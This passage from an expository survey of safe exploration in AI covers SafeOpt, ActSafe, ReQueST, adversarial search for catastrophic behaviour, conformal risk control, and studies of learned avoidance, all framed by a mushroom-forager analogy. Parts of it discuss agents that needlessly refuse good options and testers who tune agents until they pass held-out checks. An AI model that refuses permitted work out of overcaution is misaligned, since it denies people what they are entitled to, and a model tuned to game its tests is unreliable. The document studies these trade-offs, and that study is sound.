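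Assuming too high a limit does less harm. If she assumes 4 when the truth is 2, she takes smaller steps and needs more of them. She may also stop too early if there is a minimum step size, such as when she can only measure portions in tenths of a meal. She could then try the next portion with a score of at least 0.2 if she assumed a limit of 2, but she needs at least 0.4 if she assumes 4.

The method also needs a score that starts to fall before the harm is fatal. If a poison causes no symptoms until the dose is deadly, every safe portion scores 1 and the next one kills the agent. The true limit on how fast the score can fall is then so high that the agent's first safe step is almost zero.

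### Working with unreliable measurements

A forager's sense of how ill she feels varies from day to day. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm for noisy measurements like these. After each measurement, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, to estimate every option's score with a margin of error. The margin is narrow near options the agent has already measured and wide elsewhere.

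SafeOpt starts from a list of options that it can assume are safe and repeats three steps:

1. For each option on the list, take the lower end of its margin of error. Add any other option that must be safe even if the score starts there and falls at the fastest possible rate.
2. Mark the listed options that might turn out to be the best, and those where a good measurement might let it extend the list.
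3. Try the marked option with the widest margin of error, and update the estimates.

If the forager's score at the start is 1, give or take 0.3, she has to assume it is 0.7 and can count only portions up to 0.35 of a meal as safe. By measuring the starting portion again until the margin is 0.1, she can raise that limit to 0.45 without trying a new portion.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler algorithm that always tries whichever safe option looks most promising. On 100 randomly generated functions, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best option it could safely reach. The simpler algorithm sometimes got stuck because the options at the edge of its safe list were mediocre, so it never measured them carefully enough to find out whether the options beyond them were safe.

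Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds an option within ε of the best it can reach, where the designer chooses δ and ε. Because δ limits the risk over the whole run, the designer doesn't have to divide a risk budget among the steps. The number of measurements in the proof grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples it. The proof assumes that the starting options are safe, that the limit on the rate of change is correct, and that the measurement errors are bounded and average zero. It also needs an upper bound on the function's norm, which reflects roughly how large and wiggly the function is.

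Researchers tested SafeOpt on 1,682 films that 943 people had rated from 1 to 5, counting a film as unsafe for a user who rated it below the overall average. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* a 5, SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which were safe for that user. An algorithm with no safety rule suggested an unsafe film, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, on its fourth try. In another test, the algorithms chose electrical stimulation patterns using data from rats with spinal injuries, where bad patterns are often painful. In both tests, the algorithm with no safety rule soon chose something unsafe. SafeOpt rarely did, which is good enough for recommending films but may not be for stimulation that can cause pain.

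The guarantee is harder to obtain in practice than in theory. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaced the margins of error in the proof with rules of thumb, so the guarantee no longer holds. The original margins can be so wide that the algorithm never tries anything beyond its starting options. The guarantee also requires a bound on the norm, which engineers can seldom derive from what they know about a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety doesn't depend on the norm.

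LoSBO still depends on the limit on the rate of change, but other researchers dropped that limit. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version of SafeOpt for tuning small four-rotor aircraft that accepts an option as safe whenever the lower end of that option's margin is above the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to robots that must stay within several safety limits at once. An engineer who can't say how fast safety changes may prefer to rely on the margins, but the margins then have to be right far from the nearest measurement, where there is the least evidence for them.

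### Safe options beyond a gap

Suppose a mushroom is safe to eat fresh, poisonous between the third and fifth days of drying, and safe again after that. The forager could safely skip to one dried for six days, but she can't learn that it is safe by eating fresher ones. If the score changes by at most 0.5 a day, a two-day mushroom would need a score of at least 2 for her to conclude that a six-day mushroom is safe. But its score can be at most 0.5, because the score falls to 0 by the third day.

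The same thing happens whenever the options lie on a line. If a dangerous option lies between a tested option and an untested one, the tested option's score is too low to show that options as far away as the dangerous one are safe, so it can't show that the untested option, which is even farther away, is safe. The safe list is therefore always an unbroken stretch that grows only at its ends, as *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes. With two dimensions, such as drying time and boiling time, the forager might find a safe way around the dangerous options, unless they completely surround the safe ones.

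Neither more measurements nor a better algorithm with the same knowledge would help. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best option it could reach from its starting list. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses a similar standard without assuming a limit on the rate of change. An agent can meet either standard perfectly and still needlessly avoid most of the good options. A wider starting list helps more, because it gives the agent more places to expand from. The forager gains a second one if she sees someone eat a six-day mushroom and stay healthy.

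### Being able to come back

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can choose any option next, whichever one it has just tried. An agent that moves around may not be able to, because its options depend on where its last action left it. For example, a hollow may be safe to stand in but impossible to climb out of. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the SafeOpt approach to this case. Its algorithm visits a place only if the place is safe and the agent can safely get there and return to places already known to be safe.

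Moldovan and Abbeel build their whole definition of safety on returning. Imagine that someone recalls the agent at an unpredictable moment. Its policy is safe at level 0.98 if there is a single plan for the way home that would then succeed with probability at least 0.98. Three simpler definitions fail:

- The designer could forbid a list of dangerous places and actions. But the same action can be safe in one policy and unsafe in another. A frayed rope bridge may bear the forager's weight twice but not every day.
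- The agent could require that some way back exists. Suppose a cave has two exits, one of which ends in a hidden drop. The forager knows that one exit is safe, but this doesn't help her if she can't tell which.
- The agent could average its world-models and plan for the average. Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average world it opens on half of all tries, so anyone who keeps pushing will get out. In reality she has a 50% chance of staying inside for ever.

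Deciding whether any policy meets the full definition of safety is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that a computer can check quickly. It evaluates a policy in the average world, but subtracts a penalty at each step for how uncertain that step is. Any policy that passes is safe under the full definition, but the test also rejects some safe policies. In one of their examples, an unseen square could have any of five heights, only one of which would block the way back. The real chance of getting stuck is 20%, but the test treats it as 40%.

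In an earlier version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel explain that a move only has to be reversible eventually, so the agent may go down a cliff if a longer path leads back up. A move that looks unsafe can also become acceptable once the agent has seen more of the map. This requires that what the agent learns about one place inform its beliefs about others, so that it can make informed guesses about ground it hasn't visited.

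Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated Mars rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
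| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned for the average world without the penalty did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. When Moldovan and Abbeel required certainty that the rover could return, it couldn't explore at all.

These results come from one stretch of terrain, but they show why caution can increase how much an agent learns. They are less informative about lifetime risk, because the program treats its current position as home each time it makes a new plan. A level of 0.98 therefore limits the risk of each plan, not of the whole journey.

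### Practising on something similar

Anyone planning to walk a tightrope between two towers, as Philippe Petit did in New York in 1974, would want to practise on a similar wire a few feet above the ground. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE).

The agent starts with a table of analogies. For any two actions in any two situations, the table matches their possible outcomes and limits how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ. Falling off the low wire corresponds to falling off the high one, so the walker can learn how likely a deadly fall is by counting harmless falls from the low one.

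ASE computes the policy that would earn the most reward if everything uncertain turned out well. If it can show that this policy is safe, it follows it. Otherwise, it investigates only the doubtful actions that the policy would use, by taking the safe actions most similar to them.

The designer chooses the probability that ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. ASE also makes only a limited number of choices noticeably worse than those of the best safe policy. Both results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must start in a safe region where it can move freely, and it must recognize immediate dangers, so that it only has to learn which actions lead to them later. Each action on the way back from a new place must closely resemble one the agent already trusts.

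The agent must also know a minimum probability for every possible outcome, because no number of practice walks could rule out falls that were arbitrarily rare. Suppose the minimum is 10%. The theorem then allows the probabilities of matching outcomes on the two wires to differ by at most a quarter of that, or 2.5 percentage points. If a fall is possible on the high wire, it happens at least 7.5% of the time on the low one, so the chance of 100 practice walks without a fall is at most about 0.04%.

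An agent that uses analogies can cross a gap that would stop SafeOpt. One test world had five islands of safe squares surrounded by dangerous ones, and the agent could jump between islands. Three ordinary exploration algorithms entered 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states there on average, and 83, 768 and 542 in a simple platform game. ASE entered none in either world. ASE doesn't have to learn about "safe islands" that the agent could enter but not leave safely, because the best safe policy that Roderick and colleagues compare it with never goes there.

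The forager would need something that resembles eating a mushroom but can't kill her. A crumb might work, if the body reacts to crumbs and meals in corresponding ways. ASE assumes the analogies hold, so a false one could kill her, just as a wrong rate limit could.

### Safe policies for more complicated machines

SafeOpt becomes impractical when a policy has more than a few adjustable numbers, and ASE needs a finite list of situations. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm, ActSafe, for machines that move continuously, such as robots. The agent works in episodes and learns how the world responds to its actions. It keeps a set of models that fit the data, and it considers a policy only if every one of them predicts that the total penalty for unsafe behavior will stay within a limit. Among those policies, it picks the one whose results it can predict least well.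 After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring for its own sake and pursues reward.

The theorem is similar to SafeOpt's. With high probability, every episode stays within the limit, and the agent ends up with a policy close to the best one it could safely reach. The proof assumes that the world responds smoothly to the agent's actions, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. As and colleagues suggest getting that first policy from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The number of episodes in the proof grows at least with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

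ActSafe limits the *expected* cost of an episode. If death has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy with a 1% chance of killing the agent in each episode is acceptable, so a designer who wants to limit lifetime risk has to set the limit much lower.

In two standard balancing tasks, where the program stayed close to the theory, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties in ten episodes of learning. A version that relied on its best estimate of the world did incur penalties, as did an algorithm that explored without regard to safety. ActSafe earned somewhat less reward afterwards than either.

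For tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, the researchers used neural networks, which cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones before training. They therefore let every agent act for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the safety limits much less than competing methods. The forager would not survive such a warm-up, but it makes sense for a robot in a padded room with someone watching.

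### Evidence that doesn't come from trying

A small-scale test has to meet the same standard as any other evidence. Suppose edible kinds never harm mice, and the forager feeds kind 40 to a mouse. If the mouse lives, she should eat the mushroom only if fewer than about 4.9% of lethal kinds fail to kill mice.

Feeding a second mouse would help if the first might have survived by luck, because the second result would be new evidence. But if mice are immune to the poison, every mouse would survive, so testing more of them would not help.

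An agent can die in a simulator a million times without real harm, but it will learn only about dangers that the simulator's designers included or that follow from what they included. An agent can also get knowledge from parents, books or instincts without testing it, though someone or something earlier had to survive gathering it.

### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

If an agent can predict what its actions will do but doesn't know which results are bad, a person could judge its plans before it carries any of them out. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method of this kind called ReQueST, from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A program first learns how the world works from random behaviour or from safe demonstrations by an expert. It then invents sequences of behaviour, a user rates each step, and a neural network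 learns to predict the ratings. An agent starts acting in the real environment only when the user is satisfied with the predictions, and it plans ahead to get high ratings.

The program invents four kinds of behaviour sequence. Some get different ratings from several rating networks, so the user's answer will be most informative. Others have the highest predicted ratings, in case the network has wrongly learned to rate something bad highly. Others have the lowest, so that the user can point out what is dangerous. Therest are unlike any sequence the program has produced before.

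In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to a goal and avoid a trap in the far corner. During training it started next to the goal, so methods that learned from the agent's real behaviour got no data about the trap. In the test it started next to the trap. With few ratings, the ReQueST agent crashed about 90% of the time. With more, it stopped crashing and reached the goal on roughly 60% to 80% of attempts, while agents trained by the older methods kept crashing on 70% to 90%. In a car-racing game played from images, the ReQueST agent's score peaked at nearly 1,700, while scores for the other methods stayed below 1,000.

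The users in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how well real people would judge imaginary behaviour. Leike and Reddy also point out that a good model of a complicated world can be hard to get, and they name three-dimensional worlds with realistic physics as a next test. Learning the model could be dangerous, because random behaviour may lead the agent into traps. Safe demonstrations don't show what happens inside a trap. ReQueST wouldn't help the forager, who already knows which results are bad.

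Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a more general version in 2016. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hitting someone. Before the agent is deployed, a judge can read any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and decide whether it is catastrophic. The judge should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and could reasonably be expected to handle what it observed. There is no time to consult the judge once the agent is acting.

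With unlimited computing power, training would be simple. Before each real episode, we would search every possible environment for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If we found one, we would add a record of the catastrophe to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and search again. If the agent is a competent learner, the search would eventually find no more such environments.

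The search would take far too long in practice, because if the agent can see any of ten things at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. Christiano instead proposed using an adversary, a second program that stands in for the environment and earns a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. The real episode begins only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This protects the agent if the adversary is more likely than the real world to trigger the agent's mistakes. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and would not be enough alone, but could be combined with others.

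The judge is another weak point. A powerful agent might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the agent being trained. The proposal also assumes that some policy never leads to a catastrophic record, whatever the environment does. A reader noted that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an environment could produce a terrible outcome no matter how the agent acted, so the judge also has to consider whether the agent could have known better.

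An elder could give the forager this kind of training with made-up stories. He describes a grey mushroom with a ring on its stem, she says she would eat it, and he tells her it would have killed her. Her mistake does her no harm, but the elder has to know which mushrooms are poisonous.

### Whether most traps leave clues

All these methods work only if some evidence of the danger is available outside the trap. *Musings on Exploration* argues that it usually is, citing small nuclear tests and low-energy physics. Kosoy gave vacuum collapse as a counterexample, because the only experiments that reveal the danger might be ones that could trigger the collapse.

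Kosoy's counterexample is a danger that known physics allows but nobody has found, and a single counterexample doesn't refute the claim that most traps leave clues. But that claim is little help to an agent that has to avoid every trap. Kosoy answered that the agent may not need a clue if it has a theory that gives each possible kind of vacuum a probability, because it can then weigh the experiment like any other gamble. The agent may still lose the gamble, and it still faces the earlier problem of where to get the probabilities.

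The disagreement is partly about how regular the world is. A low-energy experiment is informative about a high-energy one if the same laws hold at both energies and no new effect appears in between. SafeOpt needs the same kind of regularity when it uses results from neighbouring options to estimate whether an untested one is safe. In an online discussion of how agents could learn in a world with traps, one participant compared *analytic* functions with functions defined by computer programs. Knowing an analytic function exactly on one interval is enough to work out its values everywhere else. A program may contain an instruction that takes effect only when some number passes a million, and studying smaller numbers would not reveal it. If nature is more like the analytic function, an agent can infer much more about untested options from safe ones.

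Another participant listed features of our world that help people recognize dangers in advance. Physical laws are the same everywhere and at all times, and they act locally. Most effects of an action die away. Small things often behave like large ones, so people can learn something about a nation from a city. When a tiny change has large and predictable effects, as in a computer, somebody has usually built the system that way and understands it. These features explain why people detect so many traps without falling into them, but they don't prove that there will be evidence of any particular trap.

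### Exploring one layer at a time

Evolution tries things out with almost no foresight, yet in billions of years no gene has ended all life. One participant in the discussion also conjectured that learning has gone this well because our world has layers, and a learner can explore each layer safely using knowledge gained from the earlier ones. On this view, evolution came first, then humanity as a whole, then individuals and small groups, and perhaps advanced AI would come next. Each learner is more powerful than the previous one and inherits what it discovered.

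In the conjecture, the weakest learner falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ and runs for a time T₀, with ε₀ × T₀ much smaller than 1. A stronger learner then takes over, and it also falls into traps at only a small rate because it can use what the first one found. The forager might spend 1,000 days just watching animals and smelling mushrooms, at a risk of one in a million a day, or about 0.1% in total. She would then know enough to try crumbs, and later meals. If the series of learners never ends, later ones have to be safer and safer, just as later choices do under a lifetime risk budget.

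A critic replied that most species have died out, and that people could soon have the technology to kill 99% or all of humanity. Nobody can explore the present layer completely, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. The record of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if a gene had ended all life, nobody would be here to ask about it.

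The conjecture's author answered that this was the opposite of the idea, because people already know from earlier layers that nuclear war is bad and don't need to try it. The critic still objected that an agent is seldom completely sure. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would do good, for example by eliminating other destructive technology for a long time. A Thompson sampling agent would act on that hypothesis in about one in 20 learning periods. If its beliefs didn't change, the chance of a war would pass 50% after 14 periods.

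The author thought that the agent could discard the hypothesis before acting on it, and proposed a prior that gives extra weight to worlds in which an agent could learn without losing much. The critic called this a hack, because such an agent would expect the world to be favorable in general, when it should expect the world to be favorable only in the particular ways we have reason to believe in. The critic thought worlds with safe layers were worth studying, but expected that ours is not one of them, and objected to treating an algorithm that can handle only such worlds as safe to run here.

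## Checking the agent for both kinds of error

Suppose the forager has lived in the forest for ten years, eats 60 kinds of mushroom and refuses the other 40. Her sister is about to join her and wants to know how likely the forager is to accept something lethal, and how much good food she is refusing. The sister can't find out either by watching her eat, because a living forager has not yet made a fatal mistake, however likely she is to make one, and refusing a safe mushroom looks the same as refusing a poisonous one.

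### What a clean record proves

If every trial has the same chance p of causing harm, and the trials are independent, then n trials pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless trials, the upper bound is 0.3%, still three times the forager's threshold. Reaching the limit of one in a million, which came from spreading a 1% lifetime risk over 10,000 choices, takes about 3 million harmless trials. At one dinner a day, that would take more than 8,000 years. The true chance of harm may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound means that if the chance were any higher, there would be less than a 5% probability of seeing no harm in that many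 trials.

The trials also have to be of the same sort as the choices to come. The forager's 3,650 dinners give an upper bound of about 0.08% for another dinner like them, but she already knew that those 60 kinds were safe. For an untried kind, the trials that count are first bites, and she has taken only 60. Suppose the sister doesn't know how many of the 100 kinds are lethal. If there were three, and the forager had picked her 60 at random, her chance of missing all three would have been

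(40 × 39 × 38) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 6%

Her survival therefore doesn't rule out three lethal kinds at the usual 5% level. If there are three, each of the 40 untried kinds has a 7.5% chance of being lethal. If she chose her 60 because they smelled wholesome, we can infer even less from her survival about the kinds that didn't smell wholesome.

The sister could question other foragers, but only those who survived. With two lethal kinds, about 16% of foragers who try 60 kinds at random survive. Out of 1,000 such foragers, she could meet about 158, none of whom had tried a lethal kind. To learn anything about the risk from their histories, she would also have to count the roughly 842 who died.

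A tester who already has examples of dangers needs fewer trials. Suppose one option in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent accepts at most one in 1,000 of the dangerous options. It then accepts a dangerous option on at most one choice in a million. The tester can show this with about 3,000 known dangers, if the agent refuses them all, instead of 3 million ordinary choices. The agent only has to indicate what it would do, so a wrong answer does no harm. But the tester must know how common dangers are, and the 3,000 examples must resemble the dangers the agent will meet.

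### Setting a cut-off from known dangers

Known dangers can also show how cautious to make the agent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a way to choose a cut-off from n labelled past cases so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a chosen level α. The method doesn't require the designer to know how the cases are distributed or whether the agent's suspicions are well calibrated. It picks the least cautious setting for which

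n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the n cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. For missed dangers, the loss is 1 if the agent accepts a dangerous case and 0 if it refuses, so B is 1 and the condition becomes

(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next danger as one that the agent has already missed.

Suppose a museum has specimens of 99 lethal kinds of mushroom from other forests, and the forager takes a bark-strip reading from each. As before, a darker strip means more suspicion. With α = 0.05, the number missed plus one can be at most 5, so her cut-off can miss at most four of the 99. She sets it at the fifth-lowest reading and refuses any mushroom that reads at or above it.

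Now she meets a new lethal kind. If the old and new specimens are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to turn up in any order, the new reading is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 5% chance of falling below her cut-off, because it does so only if it is among the five lowest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general version in a similar way. They imagine a cut-off chosen with the new case included, for which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The real cut-off is at least as cautious, because they calculate it as if the new case had the largest possible loss.

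A stricter target requires more specimens, however good the test is. With α = 0.001, even a cut-off that misses nothing must satisfy 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so she needs at least 999 lethal specimens. With only 99, the method uses its most cautious setting, which rejects everything. If she expects two lethal kinds in her forest and wants to keep her total risk to 1%, she can allow 0.5% for each, which takes at least 199 specimens.

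Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, where the loss was the fraction of a growth that a program failed to mark. They set the cut-off using 1,000 images and checked it on 781 others, with a target loss of α = 0.1, and repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The average loss was 0.0987, just under the target. The standard deviation was 0.0114, so the loss must have exceeded the target in many of the runs.

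The method allows this because it limits the average share of new lethal kinds missed, taken over all the collections of specimens the forager might have had. In the museum example, about one collection in 20 would give her a cut-off that misses more than 9% of new lethal kinds. If she wanted to be 95% sure that the true rate was no higher than 5%, she could let through only one of the 99 specimens instead of four. This stricter standard is easier to defend for an agent that has only one life and one collection.

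A second collection, of kinds already known to be edible, would show what share of them the cut-off makes her reject. With the weaker bark test, where the average readings of lethal and edible kinds are two standard deviations apart, a cut-off that misses 5% of lethal kinds lets her eat about 64% of edible ones. If she lowers the miss rate to 0.1%, she can eat only about 14%. With the sharper test, the figures are 99% and 82%. She can measure this error as safely as the other, because someone has already established whether each specimen is lethal or edible.

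The guarantee assumes that more caution never increases the loss. This holds for missed dangers if refusing is harmless, but a helicopter that refuses every manoeuvre may crash. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the designer chose. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it is useful only if extra caution seldom does harm.

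Several newer papers try to relax the assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for losses that can rise and fall, and for adjusting several settings at once. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the original method still works approximately if there are many more past cases than settings to choose among. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole policy, where the expected loss need not fall steadily as the setting changes.

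### Dangers of a new kind

The 5% guarantee holds only if the next danger could just as well have been one of the 99. Suppose all the museum's specimens contain poisons that darken bark, but one in five of the dangers in the new forest is a poison that leaves bark pale. The forager misses 5% of the familiar sort and all of the new sort, so her overall miss rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%

She can't detect this from the calculation she made at the museum. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe extensions of their method for populations that change, and she might give more weight to the old specimens that most resemble what grows in the new forest. But no weighting would help with a poison that none of the old specimens contains.

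Collections of known dangers also tend to leave out the ones that are hardest to recognize. A museum labels a mushroom lethal because someone ate it and other people linked the death to the mushroom. That link is easy to make when the victim dies the same night and much harder when the victim dies a year later, so the museum probably underrepresents slow poisons.

A tester can look for this weakness by holding out a whole class of known dangers. Suppose the 99 specimens fall into nine groups of 11, each with its own type of poison. The tester removes one group, sets the cut-off using the other 88 specimens, and counts how many of the removed 11 the agent would accept. The tester then puts that group back and repeats the test with each of the others. If the agent accepts nine of the 11 nerve poisons after seeing no examples of that type, its caution depends on having met the type before, and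 the tester should expect it to miss other unfamiliar types too.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran their digit experiment this way, and their most cautious agents asked for help less often with letters than with clothing. A tester who had tried only clothing would have overestimated the agents' caution.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Even if the agent refuses all 99 specimens when their groups are held out, the specimens cover only nine classes of danger. If nine classes drawn at random produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of classes the agent would miss would still be about 28%. These nine were not drawn at random. They are the classes people have discovered, so they may share features that an undiscovered class lacks.

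The held-out class also has to be new to the agent. If the forager has read about nerve poisons in a book, removing 11 specimens from a table doesn't remove what she learned. Designers can spoil the test by adjusting the agent after each failure until it passes on all nine classes. Those classes are then part of its training, so the designers need a tenth to find out whether the adjustments helped with anything else.

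### How bad luck turns into avoidance

A forager could pass every test for missed dangers and still refuse most of the good food in the forest. One likely cause is the hot stove effect, described earlier as the tendency of learners to stop sampling whatever went badly at first. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. Denrell and March proposed the effect to explain why people and organizations avoid risk and resist change, which others had usually attributed to character or culture.

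A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Many learners each choose between a familiar food that is worth 0 and a new food that is worth +2 or −1 with equal probability each time. The new food is the better choice because it is worth 0.5 on average. Each learner keeps eating the new food until their average from it falls below 0, then gives it up forever.

Let q be the probability that a learner eventually gives up. Half of them get −1 on the first try and stop. The rest have a total of 2, which must fall by three points, one at a time, before they stop. Each one-point fall happens sooner or later with probability q, so

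q = 1/2 + 1/2 × q³

The solution is q ≈ 0.62, so about 62% of the learners end up refusing the better food. Most of these stopped after a single bad meal and will always believe that the food is worth −1. The half who began with +2 overestimated it by just as much, but they kept eating, and further meals corrected their estimates. If every learner had to try the food ten times before deciding, only about 24% would give it up.

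An agent that judges options by their worst plausible value can end up in the same position without any bad luck. *The Learning Trap*, an online essay that an AI model wrote and a software engineer checked, describes a simulation with ten unfamiliar options, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. One agent held a range of possible beliefs about each unfamiliar option and took it only if even the most pessimistic belief put its value above 0. In 300 runs of 500 steps each, it never tried an unfamiliar option, so its range of beliefs never narrowed. A second agent had the same beliefs but picked at random among the options it could not rank. It soon learned which were good and earned as much as an ordinary Bayesian learner. That result depends on every bad option being survivable, because the second agent had to try options to learn which to avoid.

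### Experiments with beans and bees

Psychologists have watched people in the laboratory learn to avoid good things. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had 88 students play a computer game set on a planet where the only food was beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Some gave the player ten units of energy and others took ten away, and no simple rule told them apart. Players began with 100 units, lost one every turn and died at 0. Each turn, a bean appeared, and players saw its effect only if they chose to eat it. Each of the 36 beans appeared three times.

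Afterwards the students sorted beans into good and bad. They misjudged 39% of the good beans, which they would have avoided needlessly, and 23% of the bad ones. They also extended their dislikes to beans they had never seen. Among new beans that were equally similar to a good bean and a bad one, they judged about 61% to be bad.

To find the cause, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students, half of whom saw what each bean would have done even when they refused it. The gap between good and bad beans disappeared in this group but remained among the students who saw results only for beans they took. Describing the game in terms of gains or losses made no difference. If people paid more attention to bad outcomes, the gap should have appeared in both groups, so the more likely cause is that students learned nothing from beans they refused. The tendency to judge new beans harshly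 remained even with full information, and seems to be a separate bias.

Two further experiments changed how willing people were to take beans. In one, players solved mazes between rounds, helping an animal either to reach food or to escape a predator. Those who solved the food mazes and played for gains took 69% of the beans, against 56% for those who solved the predator mazes and played to avoid losses. In the other, players took 73% when good beans were worth 10 and bad ones cost 2, and 63% when good beans were worth 2 and bad ones cost 10. In both experiments, the group that took more beans still showed a gap, but a smaller one.

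A second line of research found that people can also settle on a rule that is too broad. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief a learning trap. This is different from the traps that this subject mainly deals with. In their task, people decided whether to approach cartoon bees to collect honey. The bees varied in four ways, such as having stripes or spots and two legs or six. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features together, such as spots and six legs, so a quarter of the bees were dangerous. People gained 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one. If they avoided a bee, they didn't find out which kind it was.

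About 20% of the participants learned the full rule, and about 45% used only one of the two features, for example by avoiding every bee with spots. The simpler rule protected them from all the dangerous bees but also made them avoid a third of the friendly ones. Since nothing bad happened when they followed it, they had no reason to doubt it, and most were convinced they had mastered the task. Rich and Gureckis tried several remedies, including giving each bee unique features, making the outcomes partly random and hiding some of the features. None of them reduced the number of people who settled on the simpler rule, and some made learning worse in general.

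The people in the trap did rather well by the forager's standard. They met her first requirement, missing no dangers, and failed only the second.

#### Later results

In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) repeated the bee task with 215 people. When people learned only from the bees they approached, 39% ended with a one-feature rule. Showing people the outcome for every bee raised their odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule about fourfold.

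Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that a quarter of the bees gave 3 points and the rest took away 1. Far fewer people then fell into the trap, and the odds in favour of the full rule were about eight times higher. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses made people pay more attention. But the reversal also changed the kind of mistake that a one-feature rule produces, and that alone may explain the result. Under the new payoffs, someone who approached every spotted bee would be approaching too many. Experience corrects that kind of error, because half of the bees they approached would sting them.

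*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that, in a task with a learning trap, preschool and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better. The children could explore safely because the experimenters had designed it so that exploring lost them only a few points.

### When the loss is fatal

All these studies measured needless avoidance in settings where mistakes had minor consequences. "Death" in the bean game meant an energy reading of 0, and Fazio and colleagues fixed the order of the first 12 beans to make an early death less likely. In later versions, a player who reached 0 started again with the same beans.

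Such settings justify much more exploration than the forest does. Suppose a player in the bee task has been avoiding spotted bees with two legs, expects to meet ten more of them and believes they are probably dangerous. Approaching one would gain her about 10 points in the long run if they are friendly and lose her 3 if they aren't, so she should try it unless she puts the chance that they are dangerous above 77%. For the forager, whose death counts for 999 times as much as a new food, the threshold is 0.1%. The experiments therefore show how avoidance persists, but not that a person would be wrong to refuse the same share of wild mushrooms.

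A long remaining life is also less of a reason to explore when a mistake can be fatal than when losses are recoverable. In another example in *The Learning Trap*, an agent can stay in a familiar place that earns 1 a day or enter an unfamiliar one once to find out what it is like. The new place may earn 2 a day, or it may do damage equal to 50 days' reward, after which the agent goes home. With 100 days left, exploring is worthwhile if the chance of a good outcome is above 34%, and with 500 days left, if it is above 9%. But if the bad outcome is death, the agent loses all its remaining days, so exploring has an expected value of 2 a day times the chance of a good outcome. That chance must therefore be above 50%, however many days are left.

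### Correcting needless refusals

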